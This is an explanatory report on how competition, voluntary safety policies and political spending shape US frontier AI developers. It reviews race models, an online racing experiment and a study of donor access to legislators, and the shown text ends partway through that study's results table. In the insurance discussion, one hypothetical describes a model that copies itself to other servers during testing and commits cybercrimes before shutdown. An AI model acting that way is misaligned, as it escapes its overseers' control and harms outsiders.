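# What shapes frontier AI development in the United States: competition, company safety policies and political spending

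## The three pressures and how their influence can be measured

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the United States, four companies lead this work: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, mainly through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Each decides how capable its next model should be, how long to test it, and who may use it. Three pressures influence those decisions: competition among the companies, the safety policies they write for themselves, and the money they and their backers spend on politics. Observers disagree about which pressure matters most, partly because their effects are hard to separate.

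### Revenue, investors and the people who decide

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to their models. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). Some companies that sell these models also compete with the two developers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and five customers account for about a quarter of its total revenue (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026).

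The largest cost is computing power, or compute. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on it, according to company filings cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company can only meet its commitments if it keeps growing fast or keeps finding investors. So far it has found them. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In October it filed to sell shares to the public, and press reports put its target near $100 billion. Google, by contrast, can pay for AI research out of the profits of its other businesses.

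Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the training and release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway.

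The Trust also elects a majority of the board. But once the shares are on sale, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling stock to the public. The commentator Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. So in practice a handful of people, including the chief executive, can stop a model.

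### How each pressure reaches a decision

Competition works partly through customers, who can move their spending to a better model. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributed partly to a period when its models compared badly with rivals' in everyday use. OpenAI's sales rose by nearly half in the same months because of demand for its newer models. Both companies were still growing at a similar pace, so customers were not leaving Anthropic in large numbers, but a company with its commitments has reason to worry about a weak quarter.

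Investors add to the pressure. Martin, a former US Treasury official, noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the week in September 2026 when company heads called for slower development. A company that fears the leader will pull further ahead may also start racing, which means developing as fast as possible because someone else might otherwise get there first. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to automate AI research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes every other kind of AI risk more likely by pushing companies to release systems before testing them properly.

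Competition for staff can push a company towards caution or away from it, which makes its effect harder to predict. Researchers may want to work where the best models are, which favours racing. But many of Anthropic's employees joined for its safety mission, and the company warned investors that it could face low morale and departures if they came to think it was not living up to its values, as Nolan reported.

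A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic issued the first version of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. For example, staff might test whether a new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. If the help is significant, the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. For this threshold, Anthropic's protections include filters that screen for dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass those filters, and security against theft of the model. The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger its models pose and how well its protections work. Finally, someone with authority has to look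 at the evidence and be willing to hold the model back.

This process can fail if the test misses the ability, the threshold is vague, or the executive decides that the benefits justify the risk. The policy is also voluntary, and the board can change it after consulting the Trust.

Of the three pressures, political spending affects developers least directly. Companies, executives and investors can give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. They can also pay for lobbying, which means trying to persuade legislators and officials directly, and which they report separately from election spending. Election money may change who sits in Congress or a state legislature, or make sitting members wary of a well-funded opponent. Lobbying may get a company's views heard while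 officials are still drafting a rule. Either can affect the laws that follow, including laws on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The spending changes what a developer does only once those laws take effect, for example by requiring a test it would have skipped or removing a state's requirement to file a report.

Officials can also put pressure on a developer for reasons unrelated to donations, so government pressure is not in itself evidence that anyone's political spending worked. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*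 (Nolan, 2026) recounts that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

### The rival views

Some observers think that competition overrides the other two pressures. Martin describes the companies as being in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better by cooperating, but neither will slow down first for fear that the other will take advantage. On this view, a company keeps a safety policy only until the policy would make it fall behind.

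Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks one company's policy can improve safety practice across the industry through a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes its rivals to adopt it too. His main example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take an interest in it. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

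Others hold that government determines how frontier AI develops, and that political spending controls government. A law or government order binds every developer at once, which no company's policy can do, so they conclude that the pressure that matters is whatever shapes the law. They would therefore watch who funds campaigns and who gets meetings with officials.

A more suspicious view is that talk of safety serves the established companies. A company with billions in revenue can afford costly tests and audits more easily than a new one can, so strict rules could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Anthropic's policy does recommend sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but that is easy to recommend, and the bills the company supports are a better test of its intentions.

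### Why influence is hard to observe

A pressure influenced a company if the company would have acted differently without it. Suppose a developer's safety policy calls for testing, and the developer tests a model for 60 days before release. The policy's influence is 60 days minus the time the company would have spent testing without the policy, which nobody can observe. The company might have tested for 50 days anyway because business customers refuse to buy unreliable models, in which case the policy accounts for ten days.

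Researchers can't observe how a company would have acted without its safety policy, so they have to find a substitute. One option is to compare the company before and after it adopted the policy, but its AI models and its rivals will also have changed. Researchers can also compare companies with strict and loose policies, although a company that writes a strict policy was probably more cautious to begin with. Formal models and laboratory experiments avoid both problems by fixing the conditions, but they leave out most of what makes a real company complicated.

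Compliance is a particularly weak guide to whether a safety policy changes what a company does. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from its more ambitious recommendations for the industry. A company that promises what it already expects to do will usually keep its promises, so its record of keeping them is little evidence of whether they changed anything. A policy that has never stopped a release may still have had a large effect, if engineers built the protections early because they knew the threshold was coming. A super PAC can likewise be influential without winning a race, if legislators drop a bill to avoid becoming its next target.

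The pressures also overlap. Anthropic's safety policy has several competitor clauses, which are passages that make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do. In one, Anthropic promises that if it has a model able to automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic delayed such a model and then released it when a rival caught up, the policy would explain the delay and competition would explain its end, though both would follow from the same clause. Political spending also overlaps with competition, because laws set some of the terms on which companies compete, such as the reports they must file and the countries where they may sell.

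The companies' own statements do not settle the matter, because they are also written for an audience. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus for investors played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also found there that Anthropic does not intend to practise pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress so that safety work and oversight can keep up, unless the rest of the industry does the same. Both accounts could be sincere, but neither shows what Anthropic would have done under different pressures.

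### An invented case: a release two months late

If a developer plans to release a model on 1 March but releases it on 1 May, saying only that it "needed more time", at least three explanations fit the delay.

| Explanation | What happens in the two months | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safety test | In February, testers get usable help with a biological weapon from the model. Engineers add filters and retest until an executive approves the release. | Dated test results from before and after the change; a signed decision to hold the model | The same filters and the same scores in May as in February |
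| Shortage of computing power | The model is ready, but the company lacks the chips to run it for millions of users. | Logs of chip use; tighter usage limits on older products; hurried purchases of capacity | Idle chips, or the launch of another demanding product in March |
| Request from officials | An agency asks for time to examine the model's hacking abilities, and the company agrees. | A dated letter or meeting note; early access for government testers | First contact with the agency only after the company had moved the date |

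Outsiders can see only some of these records. Safety testing leaves the best public record at companies that publish risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on how the company reviews models before its own staff use them. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allows the company to redact sensitive details. The policy requires each report to cover test results and protections, but it does not require them to mention postponed releases. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so the people best able to explain a delay work for the company.

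A computing shortage may show up in a company's accounts. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million loss in the third, which Rijo attributed to $5 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts. This spending suggests the company needed capacity quickly, but quarterly totals cannot show whether that need held back a particular model in a particular month. An investigator would want the company's internal logs to determine that.

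A request from officials may leave no public trace. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay of July 2026, points out that a government shutdown and a pause under a company's own policy look alike from outside, because the models go offline either way. The essay distinguishes a policy pause by three features: it concerns the next model rather than the last one, it begins before release, and it follows a rule the company accepted in advance. A pause caused by a quiet government request before release would share the first two features, so distinguishing it from one caused by a failed safety test would require both a prior rule and evidence that somebody applied it.

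Several causes can also operate at once. Suppose the engineers finish the new filters on 20 April and the extra chips arrive on 30 April. An employee could truthfully say that the failed test held up the model for 50 days, but the model would have come out on 1 May even without the failed test, because the release also needed the chips. In the strict sense, the safety policy did not influence the release date. It did change the model that customers received, which studies that count only delays would miss.

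The most telling evidence would be a delay that hurts the company's business. Suppose a rival releases a better model on 1 April and customers begin to leave. If the developer still holds its own model until the filters work, competition was not the stronger pressure in that case. Anthropic may provide a real example. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. How much this stated reason influences the company will be clearer if a competitor releases a stronger model during the pause.

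## What formal models say about competition and safety

A formal model shows how a profit-seeking company would respond if one condition changed, such as the number of rivals, while what the companies want and know stayed fixed. In most of the models below, competition can push companies into risks that each would rather avoid. The models differ on whether greater danger slows a race down and whether companies are safer when they can see each other's progress.

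### A race with a single finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

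The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

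Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, which means the spread in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
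| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the chance of disaster. But extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader with a close rival therefore drops most of its precautions. The authors were surprised that it would have kept more of them if it had known no team's capability.

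But each team in this model moves only once, so it cannot see a rival slow down and then do the same, which any agreement to hold back would require.

### Two firms that can answer each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for such responses. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold, but above it both firms face a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The disaster arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may grow as the leader's capability moves further above the threshold.

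Until a disaster occurs, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ). Its own progress, *A*ᵢ, raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress, *A*ⱼ, lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

This example uses invented values of α = 0.5, β = 0.2, *r* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.6, and assumes λ is constant whenever the leader is above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold. If they pace together, developing at speed *g*, profits grow at *g*(α − β) = 0.18 without risk. Each firm's expected total profit, as a multiple of its current profit rate, is then 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/0.22, or about 4.55. If they race together, profits grow faster but can end at any time, and the multiple is 1/(*r* − α + β + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ). Racing and pacing are worth the same at λ = 0.12.

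| Hazard λ | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 4.55 | Racing only |
| 0.16 | 3.85 | 4.55 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 4.55 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 2.86 | 4.55 | Pacing only |

In the middle rows, both firms would be better off pacing but may still race. Suppose λ is 0.16 and one firm expects the other to race no matter what. If the first firm holds its own speed to 0.6, it falls behind without avoiding any danger, because its rival carries the frontier above the threshold anyway. Its profits grow at α*g* − β = 0.1 under the same hazard, which makes its position worth 1/0.46, or 2.17, compared with 3.85 from racing. So racing is the best reply to racing, although pacing is the best reply to a rival that paces and would start racing if the other firm did.

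This trap disappears at a higher hazard because a firm that is ahead can reduce the risk by itself. A leader that paces forgoes 1 − *g* = 0.4 units of capability per unit of time. Each unit of capability raises its profit by a proportion α = 0.5, so pacing forgoes a proportion 0.2 of profit per unit of time. If the hazard λ is above 0.2, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

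In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α, and both racing and pacing are possible at the cutoffs. The range in which firms can get stuck racing against their own interests is (1 − *g*)β wide, or 0.08 here, so it widens the more each firm's progress hurts the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With *g* at 0.8 instead of 0.6, they fall to 0.06 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.16 would leave only pacing.

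"Racing only" and "pacing only" refer to strategies that depend on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider threats based on past behaviour, such as pacing until one firm stops and then racing forever. In the worked case, that threat can sustain pacing between the two cutoffs, but no threat can sustain permanent pacing below 0.12, where both firms prefer the race.

Whether firms slow down also depends on how advanced capabilities already are. If capabilities are above the threshold, the firms would have to pause, at some risk, while safety catches up. At λ = 0.16, two evenly matched firms will do so only if they are within about 0.31 units of the threshold, which means a pause of roughly half a unit of time. Beyond that distance, they lose more by waiting than they gain, so they keep racing. If an industry called for a slowdown late, its members might no longer have a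 commercial reason to join.

### Hidden models and suspicion

Companies usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag *L* between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can then race unnoticed for *L* units of time and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which is permanent by the time the rival responds.

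In the worked case with λ = 0.16, breaking away secretly becomes worthwhile once the lag exceeds about 2.9 units of time. At λ = 0.13, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit drops to about 0.6. Above λ = 0.2, the lag makes no difference. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by hosting outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. This version of their analysis assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. If an AI model can cause harm while still inside the company, hidden racing is worse than the calculation suggests.

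Information makes things safer in this model and more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model because firms can use it differently. In a single race, learning that a rival is close only gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. In a continuing race, a firm can use the same knowledge to check that its rival is still holding back, and the prospect of being caught discourages cheating.

Even in a continuing race, transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study an earlier version in which a firm that stops can never restart, and stopping removes all future risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology never advances past the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival had stopped. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster, because neither can count on the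 other to notice in time that it has stopped.

In a version of the model with suspicion, each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. Stopping first becomes attractive again only if detection gets faster still. Better monitoring could therefore fail if the companies have no reason to trust each other.

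### Whether greater danger slows a race

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, enough danger gives firms a reason to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In its model, the race is close to winner-takes-all and a catastrophe hits everyone, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a firm delays. A larger catastrophe even widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the conditions under which firms deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

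*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race for something with a negative expected value once the market passes a critical size. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

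This argument is sound if rivals will go ahead regardless. A firm that expects the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back should ignore that catastrophe when deciding, as the firm facing a committed racer did in the worked case. The argument fails if the firm's own restraint lowers the danger, either because the firm is the leader or because others would follow. Those who say competition overrides everything else are therefore making a claim about how rivals would respond as well as about profits. Records of what companies do when one of them slows down would be better evidence for that claim than any calculation of the size of the danger.

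### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the strength of the different incentives to race. In its model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The share applies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, both figures taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under a common rule that sets one share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is 6%.

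Going slower helps in this model because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Gan asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25% a month, which only compensates for receiving the payoff later. For a racing company it is 8.3%, made up of three parts:

- discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, as it does under the common rule;
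- another 0.50 points arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds and leaves the rest to its rivals;
- the contest adds 7.5 points, because arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize.

These shares describe only the last month of delay. The contest's share of the total risk is less clear, because it depends on which problem Gan fixes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because a company that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives triple weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for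 65% of the reduction. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share is 44%, less than the share from neglected harm to others.

Gan also calculated the 7.5 points as a remainder rather than measuring them. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then solved for how strong the contest would have to be to make them do so. His result shows only that if companies race that fast despite that much danger, discounting and neglected harm are too small to explain it. The 69 months are also an extreme benchmark, because the common rule cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The cut is that deep partly because the companies' payoffs exclude revenue from customers along the way. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most a year would leave the risk at 47%.

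### More companies, and one that holds back

Gan's model supports the older finding that risk rises with the number of competitors. Two companies would spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and face a 53% risk. Three would spend 50% and face a 75% risk. With four, research reaches the highest share the model allows and the risk rises to 81%. Each new company in this comparison brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, and they also find that the industry moves resources from safety to speed. Their result is useful for competition policy because it separates the effect of splitting up the industry from the effect of adding resources to it.

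In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. With few competitors, firms can put some of the extra resources into safety, so cutting developers' resources does not necessarily make them safer.

A single company restraining itself is the more relevant case for company safety policies. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction just over a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three. In UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the size of the prize. Rivals respond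 to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the line between the two, so only large cuts affect the rivals' pace.

Neither model tests Amodei's "race to the top", because neither includes recruitment. They cover only the response that works through the prize, and in that case one company's policy helps somewhat, but far less than a rule for all companies.

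A policy's effect also depends on what it restrains. In Gan's model, if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, but could still choose its own speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Companies would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Safety work makes speed less dangerous, so companies in a race use part of the benefit to go faster.

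### When customers and courts reward safety

All of these models assume that caution makes a company fall behind its competitors, but in many industries it attracts customers. People pay more for safer cars, and a manufacturer whose product injures buyers can lose sales and be held liable in court.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the economics of accidents to determine when such incentives are strong enough. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but most of the results he relies on come from research on other industries. He mainly distinguishes accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm outsiders. Customers who can judge a product's safety will pay for a safer one, and where products are close substitutes, firms may even spend more on safety than is worthwhile to win each other's customers. An AI coding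 tool that keeps breaking its users' software should lose business even if no regulator intervenes.

This works less well when buyers cannot tell how safe a product is. Reputation can partly make up for that, but Trout cites research finding that it becomes less effective as competition grows. Safety research is also largely a fixed upfront cost, so a firm with a smaller market share has fewer sales from which to recover it.

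People who aren't customers can't punish a company by taking their business elsewhere, so they have to rely on the courts. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Liability can give a company a reason to prevent such harm, but the company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A likely government rescue would weaken the incentive further. Liability would give companies no incentive to prevent a catastrophe that left no courts or customers.

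A company's financial position can make it more or less careful about safety. Owners who fear losing a profitable business to a lawsuit may take more care than the law requires, because they would lose its future earnings as well as its present assets. Firms that mainly fear going broke from poor sales tend to cut precautions. A developer with enormous spending commitments for computing power could be in either position, depending on whether it worries more about an accident or about poor sales.

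Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivalry can also delay a launch. In their model, two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, but it also reveals whether the technology is safe. Because the two systems are similar, the rival learns this without launching its own. When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, both firms may launch early. As it becomes more likely to be unsafe, each would prefer the other to go first, and fewer firms launch early than would maximise their joint profits. When the risk is higher still, neither launches early, whether they compete or cooperate.

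Choi and colleagues also calculate how much of the harm a company should pay for. A monopolist's decision to launch matches society's interest when the ratio of external harm to the company's liability equals the ratio of consumers' gains to its profit. If consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for $1 of every $3 of harm. With two competitors, this is not enough, because the reward for being first can still make them launch too early. The analysis also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. That is reasonable for a faulty product, but it leaves out the irreversible disasters in the racing models. The case that markets reward safety is therefore strongest for frequent, visible and limited harms, while the case that competition undermines safety is strongest for rare and enormous ones.

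### The numbers nobody has

Which of these results applies to the actual industry depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the worked case, firms will race at a hazard of 0.11 but might pace at 0.13, and no one can estimate the real hazard that precisely. There is also no agreed unit for how far capabilities are ahead of safety. Researchers could in principle use sales data to estimate how much one company's progress reduces another's profit, but those data would describe today's products, while the models concern systems that might permanently determine who leads the market.

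The result of Gan's calibration depends heavily on such guesses. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, the companies in his model don't race at the assumed pace, however strong the contest is. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not conditional on a rapid takeoff, so the right figure for his model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

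The models also leave out most of what is needed to compare the three pressures. Their companies maximise profit, and have no founders who fear a catastrophe for its own sake or employees who might resign over one. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain. Safety policies appear only as commitments about speed or safety spending, and campaign donations do not appear at all. Since competition is the only pressure in these models, they cannot show that it is the strongest of the three. Researchers can use laboratory races to test whether people under competitive pressure respond as the equations assume.

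## Experiments on racing, political access and paid auditors

In an experiment, researchers assign conditions at random, so a difference between groups that is too large for chance must come from the conditions. Researchers cannot randomly assign Anthropic a new rival or remove its safety policy, so the experiments below study people recruited online, politicians, voters and Indian factories. These experiments measure different outcomes, so we cannot use their results to rank the three pressures.

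### An online race with a cash prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of people to play companies in a technological race, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

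Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played safe, that player earned 0.6 and the unsafe player earned 2.4. But a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose all their points from it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had made three unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

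Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

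The payoffs may explain why the risk level made so little difference. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race, which is the average length under these rules.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, eight safe | All safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | All safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
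| All unsafe | All unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

One unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it is worth almost as much when the maximum risk is 90% as when it is 10%. A higher maximum mainly hurts players who are unsafe most of the time. The danger of a single unsafe move was small in every group, so the result does not show that people ignore danger.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first two groups had not behaved as predicted. Players in that group chose the unsafe move 64% of the time. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the differences between risk levels were not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

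### What the players responded to

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for patterns they had not registered in advance. Players were more likely to move unsafely if their rival had just done so. A rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607). A player with a 50% chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move would have a 65% chance after an unsafe one. This estimate is for players who had just moved safely and were about level in the race.

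When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was behind also raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third.

Exploratory results are weaker evidence because researchers who test many patterns will find some by chance. On average, one in 20 tests of effects that do not exist will pass the usual 5% threshold. The effect of falling behind barely passes, at 4.8%, and a simpler analysis that does not separate cases by the players' last moves shows no clear effect of position. The evidence for a response to a rival's unsafe move is stronger, but the estimated size of the response depends on the method. In a model closer to the registered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio drops from 1.8 to 1.3 and narrowly misses the threshold.

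Fernández Domingos and Han attribute trailing players' risk-taking to fear of falling behind, but the rules suggest another reason. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could earn extra points from unsafe moves without risking one. A real company in second place can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

To isolate each player's own incentives, the researchers made an unsafe move dangerous only to the player who made it. The rival might lose the race but was in no danger from that player's technology. In most of the formal race models, a disaster hits everyone. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a shared danger would lead people to hold back together or to conclude that the rival will go ahead anyway. It also cannot show how much unsafe play competition caused, because it had no comparison group of people who developed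 the technology without a rival.

People respond to what a rival does, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace together only if each would respond to the other's racing, and these players did seem to respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also review earlier contest experiments, which found that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize.

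But the players saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a company cannot easily see how carefully a competitor is testing an unreleased model. They also played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, with no safety staff, customers or regulators to answer to. The experiment does not show whether executives with billions of dollars at stake would be more or less cautious.

### Whether donors get better meetings

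Political donors may get more attention from legislators, but they also tend to give to legislators who already agree with them. To separate the two, Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members from the same party, asking each for a meeting with about a dozen of the group's local members.

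All the members who had agreed to attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors, and the emails to the other 127 called them constituents.

| Most senior person who met the group | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director | 18.8% | 5.5% |
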